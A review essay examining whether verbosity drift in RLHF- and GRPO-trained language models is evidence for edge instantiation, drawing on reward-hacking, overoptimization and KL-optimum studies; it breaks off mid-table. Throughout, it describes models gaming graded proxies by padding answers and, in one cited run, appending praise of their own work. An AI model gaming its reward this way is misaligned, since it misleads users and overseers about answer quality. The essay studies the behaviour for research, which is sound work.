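# Verbosity Drift as Evidence for Edge Instantiation in Gradient-Trained Language Models

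## Edge instantiation, graded proxies and wordy chatbots

In verbosity drift, a language model's answers grow longer during training than their content requires. Developers build chatbots in two broad stages. They first train a network on large amounts of text to predict the next word. They then score its answers and adjust its weights, in many small steps, so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. Verbosity drift arises in the scoring stage, usually without anyone intending it.

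In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as naming three symptoms or advising the user to see a doctor. Another language model checked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When three leading models judged the answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings on a seven-point scale rose by about a point for completeness, but fell from 5.71 to 2.80 for conciseness and from 4.85 to 4.00 for factual correctness.

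A likely reason is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, and under 9% to criteria that it meets by avoiding errors or unwanted content. Longer answers to the same prompt met more criteria of the first kind (a correlation of 0.53) but no more of the second. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They also trained each configuration only once, and all their judges were language models.

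The answers were nearly three times as long, though nobody had asked for longer ones. Edge instantiation, an older argument about powerful optimizers, holds that the option scoring highest on an imperfect goal tends to be a strange extreme rather than the normal case the goal's designers had in mind. A padded medical answer might be a small, mild example of this, or it might be an ordinary side effect of a badly weighted checklist.

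### The argument about extremes

In *Edge instantiation*, a wiki page last edited in March 2016, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with an example from the researcher Bill Hibbard. Hibbard proposed giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently capable system would instead fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the score counts smiles and the designers haven't constrained their size, a limited amount of matter scores highest when each smile is as small as possible. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to drive the unconstrained aspects to extreme values.

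Edge instantiation is the claim that a search for the highest score goes wrong systematically, towards the edge of what is possible. Ambiguity alone would not produce this pattern, because a random pick from the many things that resemble a smile might surprise the designers in all sorts of ways. A related Arbital entry, *Unforeseen maximum*, covers the wider class of cases in which designers picture a pleasant high-scoring outcome and overlook one that scores higher still. Edge instantiation also predicts that the overlooked outcome will be extreme.

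Yudkowsky's other main example is a machine told to fill a cauldron. The designers have four buckets of water in mind, but their scoring rule goes up with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four and the machine floods the workplace. If they then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds helper machines, which build more helpers, and the workplace floods again. The page thus makes two separate claims, that the maximum of an imperfect goal lies at an extreme and that forbidding that extreme moves the maximum to another one.

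A simple yes-or-no goal does not obviously avoid edge instantiation. Suppose the machine gets 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. It can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by refilling the cauldron repeatedly in case something goes wrong.

The argument rests on two premises. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, so capability alone does not lead it to what people meant. The other is that human values are complex. If they were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring option would be what people wanted. Yudkowsky applies the argument to advanced agents, which search far more options than a person can survey. He thinks the problem is much less severe in weaker systems, and he predicts that its early forms will look easy to patch. A chatbot in training differs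 greatly from the machine with the cauldron, because its weights change in small steps from their current values and nothing searches the whole space of possible answers.

### How human preferences become a score

The usual setting for verbosity drift is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method from instruction tuning, which produces a model that can respond to requests, through reward model training to the final optimization.

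Preference data come in pairs. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers work this way because, as Lambert explains, they cannot write down a precise formula for what people want from an answer. They then train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single number, so that its numbers predict the annotators' choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

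$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points to 88%. The rule has no score at which an answer counts as good enough.

In the reinforcement-learning step the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the chatbot's weights towards the answers that scored well. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give the objective as

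$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r_\phi$ the reward model and $\pi_\theta$ the chatbot in training. The second term, the KL penalty, is $\beta$ times a measure of how far the chatbot's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the same chatbot before reinforcement learning. A high $\beta$ keeps the chatbot close to the reference model, while a $\beta$ of zero leaves only the reward to maximize. In theory, this objective has an exact optimal solution.

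Wordiness can start with the annotators. Complex answers are hard to judge, and people often take length as a sign of thoroughness, as Wang and colleagues describe. The reward model learns this preference for length along with the annotators' other preferences, and training then pushes the chatbot toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

### Graded and pass/fail scores

A reward model is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. It is graded, meaning that it can take many values, so one acceptable answer can still outscore another. A pass/fail proxy has only two values and can be based on whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right or whether a program passes its tests. A rubric made up of yes-or-no criteria is still graded, because the sum can take many values.

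The difference between pass/fail and graded proxies matters most once answers are already good. The medical run used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to one prompt and rewards each relative to the group. If every answer in the group passes a pass/fail check, all the rewards are equal and the check has no effect on training. With a graded proxy, some answers nearly always score higher than others. Common versions of GRPO also divide each relative reward by the spread of scores within the group, so in a group of two, scores of 0.90 and 0.92 produce as strong a push as scores of 0.10 and 0.90. A trivial difference between answers, such as one more disclaimer, can then steer training.

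*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports an ablation that added a graded bonus to a verifier, which rewards an answer for obeying the constraints in a request. Answers that earned something from the verifier also received the bonus, which grew with the average probability that the reference model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word). The bonus was meant to favour natural text, but the model drifted into long, repetitive answers because repetition is highly predictable. Mean length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, although the bonus had no explicit length term. The share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177, and judged quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they do not cleanly separate the effect of the bonus from that of the verifier.

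Answer length also changes under pass/fail rewards. If longer reasoning makes a correct answer more likely, training will favour it, much as the cauldron machine gains by refilling. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the median answer became shorter in two models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, during training on verifier rewards. It contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose answers grew steadily longer. Whether answers lengthen or shorten under a pass/fail reward seems to depend on the task and the starting model.

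### Three tests

Evidence of drift can support claims of very different strength, and three tests keep them apart.

The weakest claim is directional drift, meaning that behaviour moved in the direction the proxy rewards. The medical run meets this standard because its rubrics mostly rewarded content, and the answers came to include much more of it.

A test for a boundary solution is whether behaviour reached a limit of what was possible. The medical run fails this test, at least on its own score, since the trained model still met only about 43% of the rubric weight, up from 29%. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer candidate, in which Qwen3 8B was trained on rubric scores for legal and financial questions with no effective KL penalty. Mean answer length rose from roughly 1,900 tokens on the legal questions and 2,400 on the financial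 ones to about 4,900, against a cap of 5,000. By the end, between 35% and 96% of answers hit the cap and broke off. The engineers chose that cap, however, so although growth had not stopped on its own by 5,000 tokens, it is unclear where it would have stopped.

Reaching a limit also doesn't prove maximization. In another run from the same study, a small model trained on medical questions with a very unreliable grader went from 808 tokens per answer to about one, and scored below its starting level. That looks more like a breakdown than a search that found the maximum.

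The remaining test is for overoptimization, in which real quality falls while the proxy score rises. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones from the same task. An overoptimized model scores better on new prompts too, but the score no longer reflects what people wanted. Detecting this requires a measure of quality that the training did not use. In the medical run, the ratings given without the rubric are such a measure, and they fell overall from 4.91 to 3.89. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the run with a weaker grader, results on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the training score kept rising. Plesner and colleagues have no comparable measure and say they cannot tell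 useful elaboration from exploitation. Their reference judges gave the trained models higher marks, but on the same kind of rubric.

Showing edge instantiation takes more than directional drift, because any training that works produces such drift. If a proxy peaked at answers 20% longer than people would like, training on it would lengthen answers by about 20% and then stop, without reaching an extreme. Edge instantiation is a claim about where the proxy's score is highest, so evidence for it has to show behaviour moving toward a limit where the outcome is bad by the designers' own standards. In the medical run, quality fell without behaviour moving toward a limit, which is compatible with a proxy whose peak is merely in the wrong place. Testing the claim that blocking one extreme leads to another requires a different experiment, in which developers block longer answers and observe what increases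 instead.

### Why wordiness makes a convenient case

Researchers can measure verbosity by counting tokens. Detecting most other faults that training might amplify, such as flattery or false confidence, requires a judge, which may share the bias under study. A length cap also lets researchers see when a model reaches a limit.

Wordiness is also common. Wang and colleagues call exploiting style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Lambert calls length "Goodhart's favorite axis", after the economist's rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The pattern extends well beyond medical rubrics. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary RLHF lengthened Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. In *Writing-Zero* (2025),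 a 32-billion-parameter model trained on creative writing against a conventional reward model began appending explanations and praise of its own work, which made up more than a fifth of its average output.

Verbosity is also a fairly harmless fault. A bloated answer wastes the reader's time and the operator's computing budget, so researchers can provoke the fault on purpose, let it run its course and try again with a different reward, which they could hardly do with a dangerous one. But extra length sometimes adds substance. Researchers can use token counts to determine whether answers grew and whether they hit the cap, but they still need a judge to assess whether the answers got worse.

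## What the mathematics predicts for a graded score

The RLHF objective increases with reward and decreases with distance from the reference model. It has a single optimum, which a short calculation is enough to derive. Depending on the shape of the reward and the strength of the penalty, the optimal model can give slightly longer answers than the reference model or answers that reach the length cap.

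### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt $x$, the best distribution over answers $y$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers. In words, multiply each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this by rewriting the objective for an arbitrary distribution $\pi$:

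$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective therefore reaches its maximum only at $\pi = \pi^*$.

Only differences in reward matter here. If β is 0.05 and one answer scores 0.1 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's becomes about 7.4 times what it was before. Answers with equal rewards keep their old proportions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the reference model can produce. That limit is the closest match to edge instantiation. The restriction to what the reference model can produce is weak in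 theory, because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula to verifiable rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the formula multiplies the weight of every correct answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so the mix of long and short answers among the correct ones doesn't change. The average length of all answers changes only if the reference model's correct and wrong answers differ in average length. Under a graded score, any tendency for longer answers to score higher shifts the mix toward them.

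When optimization pressure is weak (large β), the mean length at the optimum differs from the reference model's mean length by approximately the covariance of length and reward under the reference model, divided by β. Upward drift in length therefore requires only that longer answers score slightly better on average.

### A reward for every extra token

Suppose that the reward rises by a fixed amount $a$ with each token and depends on nothing else, and that the reference model's answers average 200 tokens. The outcome then depends on the ratio $a/\beta$ and on how the reference lengths vary.

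If lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 60 tokens, the exponential factor shifts the whole distribution up by $(a/\beta) \times 60^2$ tokens without widening it. The mean is 209 tokens when $a/\beta$ is 0.0025 and about 222 when it is 0.006.

Suppose instead that the reference model has a constant 0.5% chance of stopping at each token, which also gives a mean of 200. Each further token multiplies the probability of an answer by 0.995, while the reward multiplies it by $e^{a/\beta}$. When $a/\beta = 0.0025$, the product of these two factors is about 0.9975, so the chance of stopping at each token falls by about half and the mean rises to about 398.5. When $a/\beta$ exceeds $-\ln 0.995$, or about 0.00501, the product exceeds 1 and longer answers always outweigh shorter ones. No finite optimum then exists, and only the cap limits length.

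The two cases differ in spread as well as in the tail, since constant stopping has a standard deviation of about 200 tokens. A bell curve with the same standard deviation would give means of 300 and 440 tokens, ignoring the negative lengths it allows. Spread therefore accounts for roughly half of the extra growth at a ratio of 0.0025. But a bell curve has a finite optimum at every ratio, so constant stopping must lose its finite optimum because its tail thins slowly.

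| Reference lengths (mean 200) and reward | Mean at a/β = 0.0025 | Mean at a/β = 0.006 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 60 | 209 | 222 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 200 | 300 | 440 |
| Constant 0.5% chance of stopping | about 398 | no finite optimum |
| Constant 0.5% chance of stopping, reward flat beyond 400 tokens | 265 | 359 |

When there is no finite optimum, the engineers' cap sets the length. Under constant stopping and a ratio of 0.006, the mean length is about 4,200 tokens with a cap of 5,000 and about 9,200 with a cap of 10,000, if answers that the cap cuts off still earn credit for every token. A run whose mean length depends this strongly on the cap has reached a boundary solution, and engineers could check for one by raising the cap and training again.

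In the last row of the table, the reward again rises by $a$ per token but levels off at 400 tokens. The optimum is now interior, meaning that it lies below any length cap and does not change when the cap does. Even as β goes to zero, the mean approaches only about 600 tokens, because all answers longer than 400 tokens score the same and the reference model's stopping rate sets their relative probabilities. A reward that rises more and more slowly, such as one proportional to the logarithm of the length, also gives a finite mean for every positive β, but that mean grows without limit as β shrinks.

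A rubric score has to level off, because an answer can at most meet every criterion. The trained model in the medical run scored far below that maximum, so its score was probably still rising with length. The Bradley–Terry rule does not guarantee that a reward model's score has a maximum. Even when a score peaks at an intermediate length, that length can be greater than readers want, which is the misplaced peak described earlier.

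### Why the push continues when answers are already good

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, defines the advantage of answer $i$ as its reward compared with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Four answers that score 0.970, 0.971, 0.972 and 0.973 have advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 give the same advantages, even though those answers range from very poor to perfect. If all four answers receive the same pass mark, their advantages are all zero.

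Residual training pressure is the push that remains in the group with scores around 0.97. Any graded score produces some of this pressure, but without the division, the advantages in that group would be 300 times smaller than in the widely spread group, and the pressure would fade as scores converged. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division as the step that makes GRPO's objective differ from that of Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits it.

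A strong push produces drift only if a bias points it the same way in group after group. If the small differences in score are pure noise, the longest answer scores highest in one group and the shortest in the next, and the pushes largely cancel. Dividing by the group's spread makes a consistent bias matter more as the answers improve. Suppose each extra token adds 0.0001 to the score, lengths have a standard deviation of 60 tokens, and differences in quality, which are unrelated to length, have a standard deviation of 0.1. The group's spread is then about 0.1, and after division an extra token is worth about 0.001. Once training has made all the answers equally good, only length varies, so the spread drops to 0.006 and an extra token is worth about 0.017. The same bias now affects training nearly 17 times as strongly. In this final state the size of the bias cancels out, because halving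 it would halve the spread too.

Experiments support this account of small differences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) removed the division in a run with a Bradley–Terry reward model, and the answers improved in quality and variety. The division made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same magnification in image generators, where nearly equal scores turned into large advantages and drove the models towards extreme outputs. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that it also happens in language-model agents when every attempt in a group fails, and tiny differences in a supplementary reward grow to full size.

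Many implementations, including *AgentMath* (2025), limit the magnification by adding a small constant to the standard deviation, which damps the advantages once the spread is as small as the constant. A KL penalty also restrains the policy, but it has less effect relative to a magnified reward. Dividing rewards by a spread of 0.006 shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as multiplying the penalty's coefficient, β, by 0.006, which would reduce the β in *DeepSeekMath* from 0.04 to 0.00024. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omit the penalty to encourage exploration.

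Residual pressure can explain why length keeps growing after quality has levelled off. This pressure disappears as soon as longer answers stop scoring higher, so it does not imply that growth continues to a limit.

### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the result closest to Yudkowsky's argument. In their model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world, and the person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. No attribute $k$ can fall below a floor $b_k$. A machine receives a proxy that rises with $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$, and does not depend on the others. They assume the machine optimizes completely, so the proxy score eventually approaches its highest possible value.

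Their first theorem states that if this process settles at a state $s^*$, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor:

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every omitted attribute } k$$

Once the process settles, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and score higher.

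Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that ending at the floor need not be bad, but their second theorem gives a condition under which it must be. The condition is that for every utility level $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, any change to the world, taken far enough, leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The condition guarantees that for any $u$, however low, complete optimization brings utility down to $u$ or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. It is also necessary for such a guarantee to cover every incomplete proxy. The condition holds, for example, when utility and cost are each a sum over attributes, every attribute's marginal benefit relative to its cost never rises and shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, and marginal costs stay above some positive minimum.

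In a chatbot's answer, content and brevity compete. Optimizing a proxy that counts only content should drive brevity to its floor, which is a boundary solution. The size of the loss depends on how low that floor is. A cap of 5,000 tokens keeps the floor fairly high, which limits how bad a bloated answer can be. Verbosity can therefore illustrate the theorem about floors, but not the one about unlimited loss.

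Neither theorem describes ordinary RLHF exactly. Their model has no KL penalty, and its proxy gives the omitted attributes no weight. An RLHF reward model scores the whole answer and may well penalize obvious padding. If brevity carries even a small weight, the theorem no longer implies that it falls to its minimum. The medical rubrics were between these two cases, since they gave a little weight to things to avoid.

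Later theory shows that a wrong weight can be enough to cause harm in some settings. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can reach a goal worth $M$ only after long stretches without reward. If the proxy gives a reward of just $M/20$ for a stepping stone on the way, the agent earns the most proxy reward by staying there forever. A chatbot writing one answer has no stepping stone to stay at, so the example doesn't carry over directly, but it weakens the idea that only complete omissions are dangerous.

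Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also explain why training on an imperfect proxy can help at first. If the proxy covers the attributes that people currently value most relative to the resources they require, and the machine doesn't waste resources, then small improvements in the proxy near the starting point also raise real utility. Real utility falls later, when those attributes are plentiful and the omitted ones are scarce. In theory, people can keep real utility rising by revising the proxy at regular intervals, or by holding the omitted attributes constant.

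### Real quality against proxy score

Measurements show the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human judgments by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

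With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\mathrm{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \log d)$$

The left-hand curve is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. The right-hand curve is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are fitted separately for each method, and $\beta'$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient β. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta'$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta' - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Beyond the peak, the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

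These curves bear on both the test for overoptimization and its cause. If the proxy were simply real quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may score longer answers higher without limit. Gao and colleagues report seeing overlong answers in other experiments with the same setup, but the curves don't plot length or show whether any behaviour reached a limit.

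One result goes against a simple reading of Yudkowsky's claim about advanced agents. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is weak evidence because it compares only two model sizes and the models date from 2022.

Later work extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the real improvement $\Delta$ that $M$ comparisons can support when the KL divergence may not exceed $K$:

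$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of real quality, which the derivation assumes to be bell-shaped and independent across answers, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithmic term, moving further from the reference model cannot raise the ceiling. Extra data raises it slowly, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only about 40% when $M$ goes from 600 to 300,000. Aouad and colleagues tested that range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The square-root-log curve fitted the peak gold scores well ($R^2$ of 0.992 in the main test), though a plain logarithm did almost as well (0.990). They reweighted or selected from a fixed pool of 8,192 answers per prompt and did not train a chatbot, so their results describe the optimum but not how training would approach it.

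### How the proxy's errors are distributed

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is real utility and $X$ is error, and ask whether a KL penalty protects $V$. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

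which means that large values thin out more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, another model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero. Such a model behaves normally almost all the time but, with probability $c/t$, gives an answer whose reward exceeds a huge threshold $t$. This raises the average reward by at least about $c$. The KL divergence is roughly $(c/t)\log(1/\Pr(X > t))$, where $\Pr(X > t)$ is the reference model's probability of exceeding the threshold, and it shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. If the real utility $V$ is light-tailed, its average ends up no higher than under the reference model.

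The threshold in the length example follows from the same arithmetic. Under constant stopping, the chance that an answer exceeds $t$ tokens falls as $e^{-0.00501t}$, so adding $c$ tokens to the average in this way adds about $0.00501c$ to the KL divergence at any $t$. The reward for those tokens is $ac$, which exceeds the KL penalty when $a/\beta$ is greater than 0.00501. Constant stopping is light-tailed by the definition above, so a light tail alone does not rule out runaway length.

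Kwa and colleagues prove a reassuring result for light tails, though under more assumptions. If $X$ and $V$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper bound, then relaxing the penalty makes the average of $V$ grow without limit. Padding probably violates independence, because the answers that the proxy overrates for their length are the ones that have become worse to read. Kwa and colleagues think that independence fails in practice, and suggest that dependence between error and utility explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models appear to have light tails.

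Their evidence on tails comes from two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately bell-shaped, and so did the scores that a smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B gave to random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for texts with unusually high rewards also found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. A rubric score between 0 and 1 cannot be heavy-tailed.

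Heavy-tailed failure would also look different from verbosity drift. Most answers would stay the same and a few would be bizarre, so the average token count might hardly change. A boundary test would have to examine the rare extreme answers, and a quality test might show the proxy score rising while average quality neither fell nor improved.

### Where training stops

Engineers end most runs after a set number of steps or when a benchmark stops improving, and the model may still be far from the optimum $\pi^*$ at that point. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows that the objective for a model $\pi$ is below its maximum by exactly $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. With β at 0.01, a model that is still 10 nats from the optimum is only 0.1 below the maximum. When the penalty is weak, training can therefore look nearly finished while the model's behaviour is still far from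 what the formula predicts.

The training algorithm also learns only from answers that the current model writes. If the model never writes a 5,000-token answer, the reward for one cannot affect training, however high it would be. The model has to reach that length through answers of 300, 500 and 1,000 tokens, each of which must score higher than slightly shorter answers. Yudkowsky's machine could skip those steps.

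Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and the divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Adding a penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made the run converge sooner, much like stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Two runs with the same optimum can also end in different places. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares lowering β with periodically replacing the reference model with the current one. After $k$ rounds of replacement, the optimum is the same as for a single run with $\beta/k$. In the experiments, the two methods reached similar proxy rewards, but real reward was significantly higher with replacement, which the shared optimum cannot explain.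 GRPO's division by the spread also changes where training settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that depend on the other answers in the group. In that setting, the division shifted the predicted balance between two answers by up to 0.19, and trained models with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the prediction.

A final length of 600 tokens could therefore mean either that the reward levels off or that the optimum is at the cap and the run ended too early to reach it. Longer training could distinguish the two, since length should level off by itself in the first case and keep climbing in the second.

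## Training experiments in which the grader favours length

Several early RLHF experiments produced longer answers, and most researchers dismissed the growth as a side effect of the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied this growth directly. Its models are small by today's standards, but it measured how much of the reward came from length, which cannot be determined from token counts alone.

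### Longer answers on three datasets

Singhal and colleagues took instruction-following versions of Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, and trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm before GRPO. The reward models were built from three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions from the StackExchange websites, with the more upvoted answer in each pair labelled as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies to each prompt, and one was deliberately made worse, for example by telling the model to be unhelpful.

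Mean response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Before training, the WebGPT model answered a question about why adults don't roll out of bed with one sentence about muscle memory. After training, it answered with seven sentences, including one saying that some people may simply choose to stay in the same position.

All three runs pass the test for directional drift, because the reward models scored longer answers higher. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, which gave shorter answers somewhat higher scores (a correlation with length of about −0.3), perhaps because a brief refusal is often harmless. PPO against that reward model did not lengthen the answers, though they eventually began to look strange. PPO therefore does not lengthen answers under every reward model.

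The boundary test gives a different result for each dataset. Test answers were capped at 256 tokens. On Stack the mean was 257, which matches the cap if we allow for a one-token difference in counting, so practically every answer reached it, even though the researchers had set the cap at twice the training software's default. But the Stack model's answers already averaged 203 tokens before training, so they had little room to grow. The WebGPT model came close to the cap, at 230 tokens, although training had cut its answers off at 156. Training had probably made it rare for the model to stop before 156 tokens, and it kept writing when the cap was higher. The RLCD model stopped well short of either cap.

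None of the runs shows overoptimization. Singhal and colleagues used twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, to compare answers from before and after training. The annotators preferred the trained model in 58% of comparisons on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Reward model scores had risen by 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94 points, which under the Bradley–Terry rule corresponds to win rates of roughly 69%, 71% and 72%. The scores thus overstated the improvement, but quality did not fall below its starting level on this measure. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may also favour length.

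### Comparing answers of equal length

A trained model might score higher because its answers are better at any given length, or because it now writes answers of a length that scores higher. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. They took the difference in average reward within each bucket, then averaged these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket. If answers of 100 to 119 tokens score 0.30 on average before training and 0.32 after it, the difference for that bucket is 0.02, even if training has made many answers too long to fall in it.

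On WebGPT, 0.02 of the 0.82 gain in reward, or 2%, remained at equal length. The share was 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. The length cap may partly explain Stack's higher share, since a model that can't write much more must raise its reward mostly in other ways.

The 2% is less reliable than it looks because few WebGPT answers were as short after training as the originals. Few buckets therefore held answers of both kinds. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis on runs with a KL penalty three times as strong, in which lengths overlapped more. The shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%. On WebGPT and RLCD, length still accounted for at least four-fifths of the gain.

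The method also credits length with the effects of any other changes that come with it. In one WebGPT example, the question was which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. The starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed all the other options at length. The bucket analysis counts such a change as a gain from length, even though the longer answer is also correct. The analysis shows where the reward came from, but not whether the extra words were padding.

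### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then threw out the learned reward model and rewarded length directly:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. They chose targets that would lengthen answers without making them too long. For comparison, they had the starting model write eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest. The table gives mean length in tokens and the share of comparisons won against the starting model.

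| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target length $L$ | 156 | 250 | 120 |
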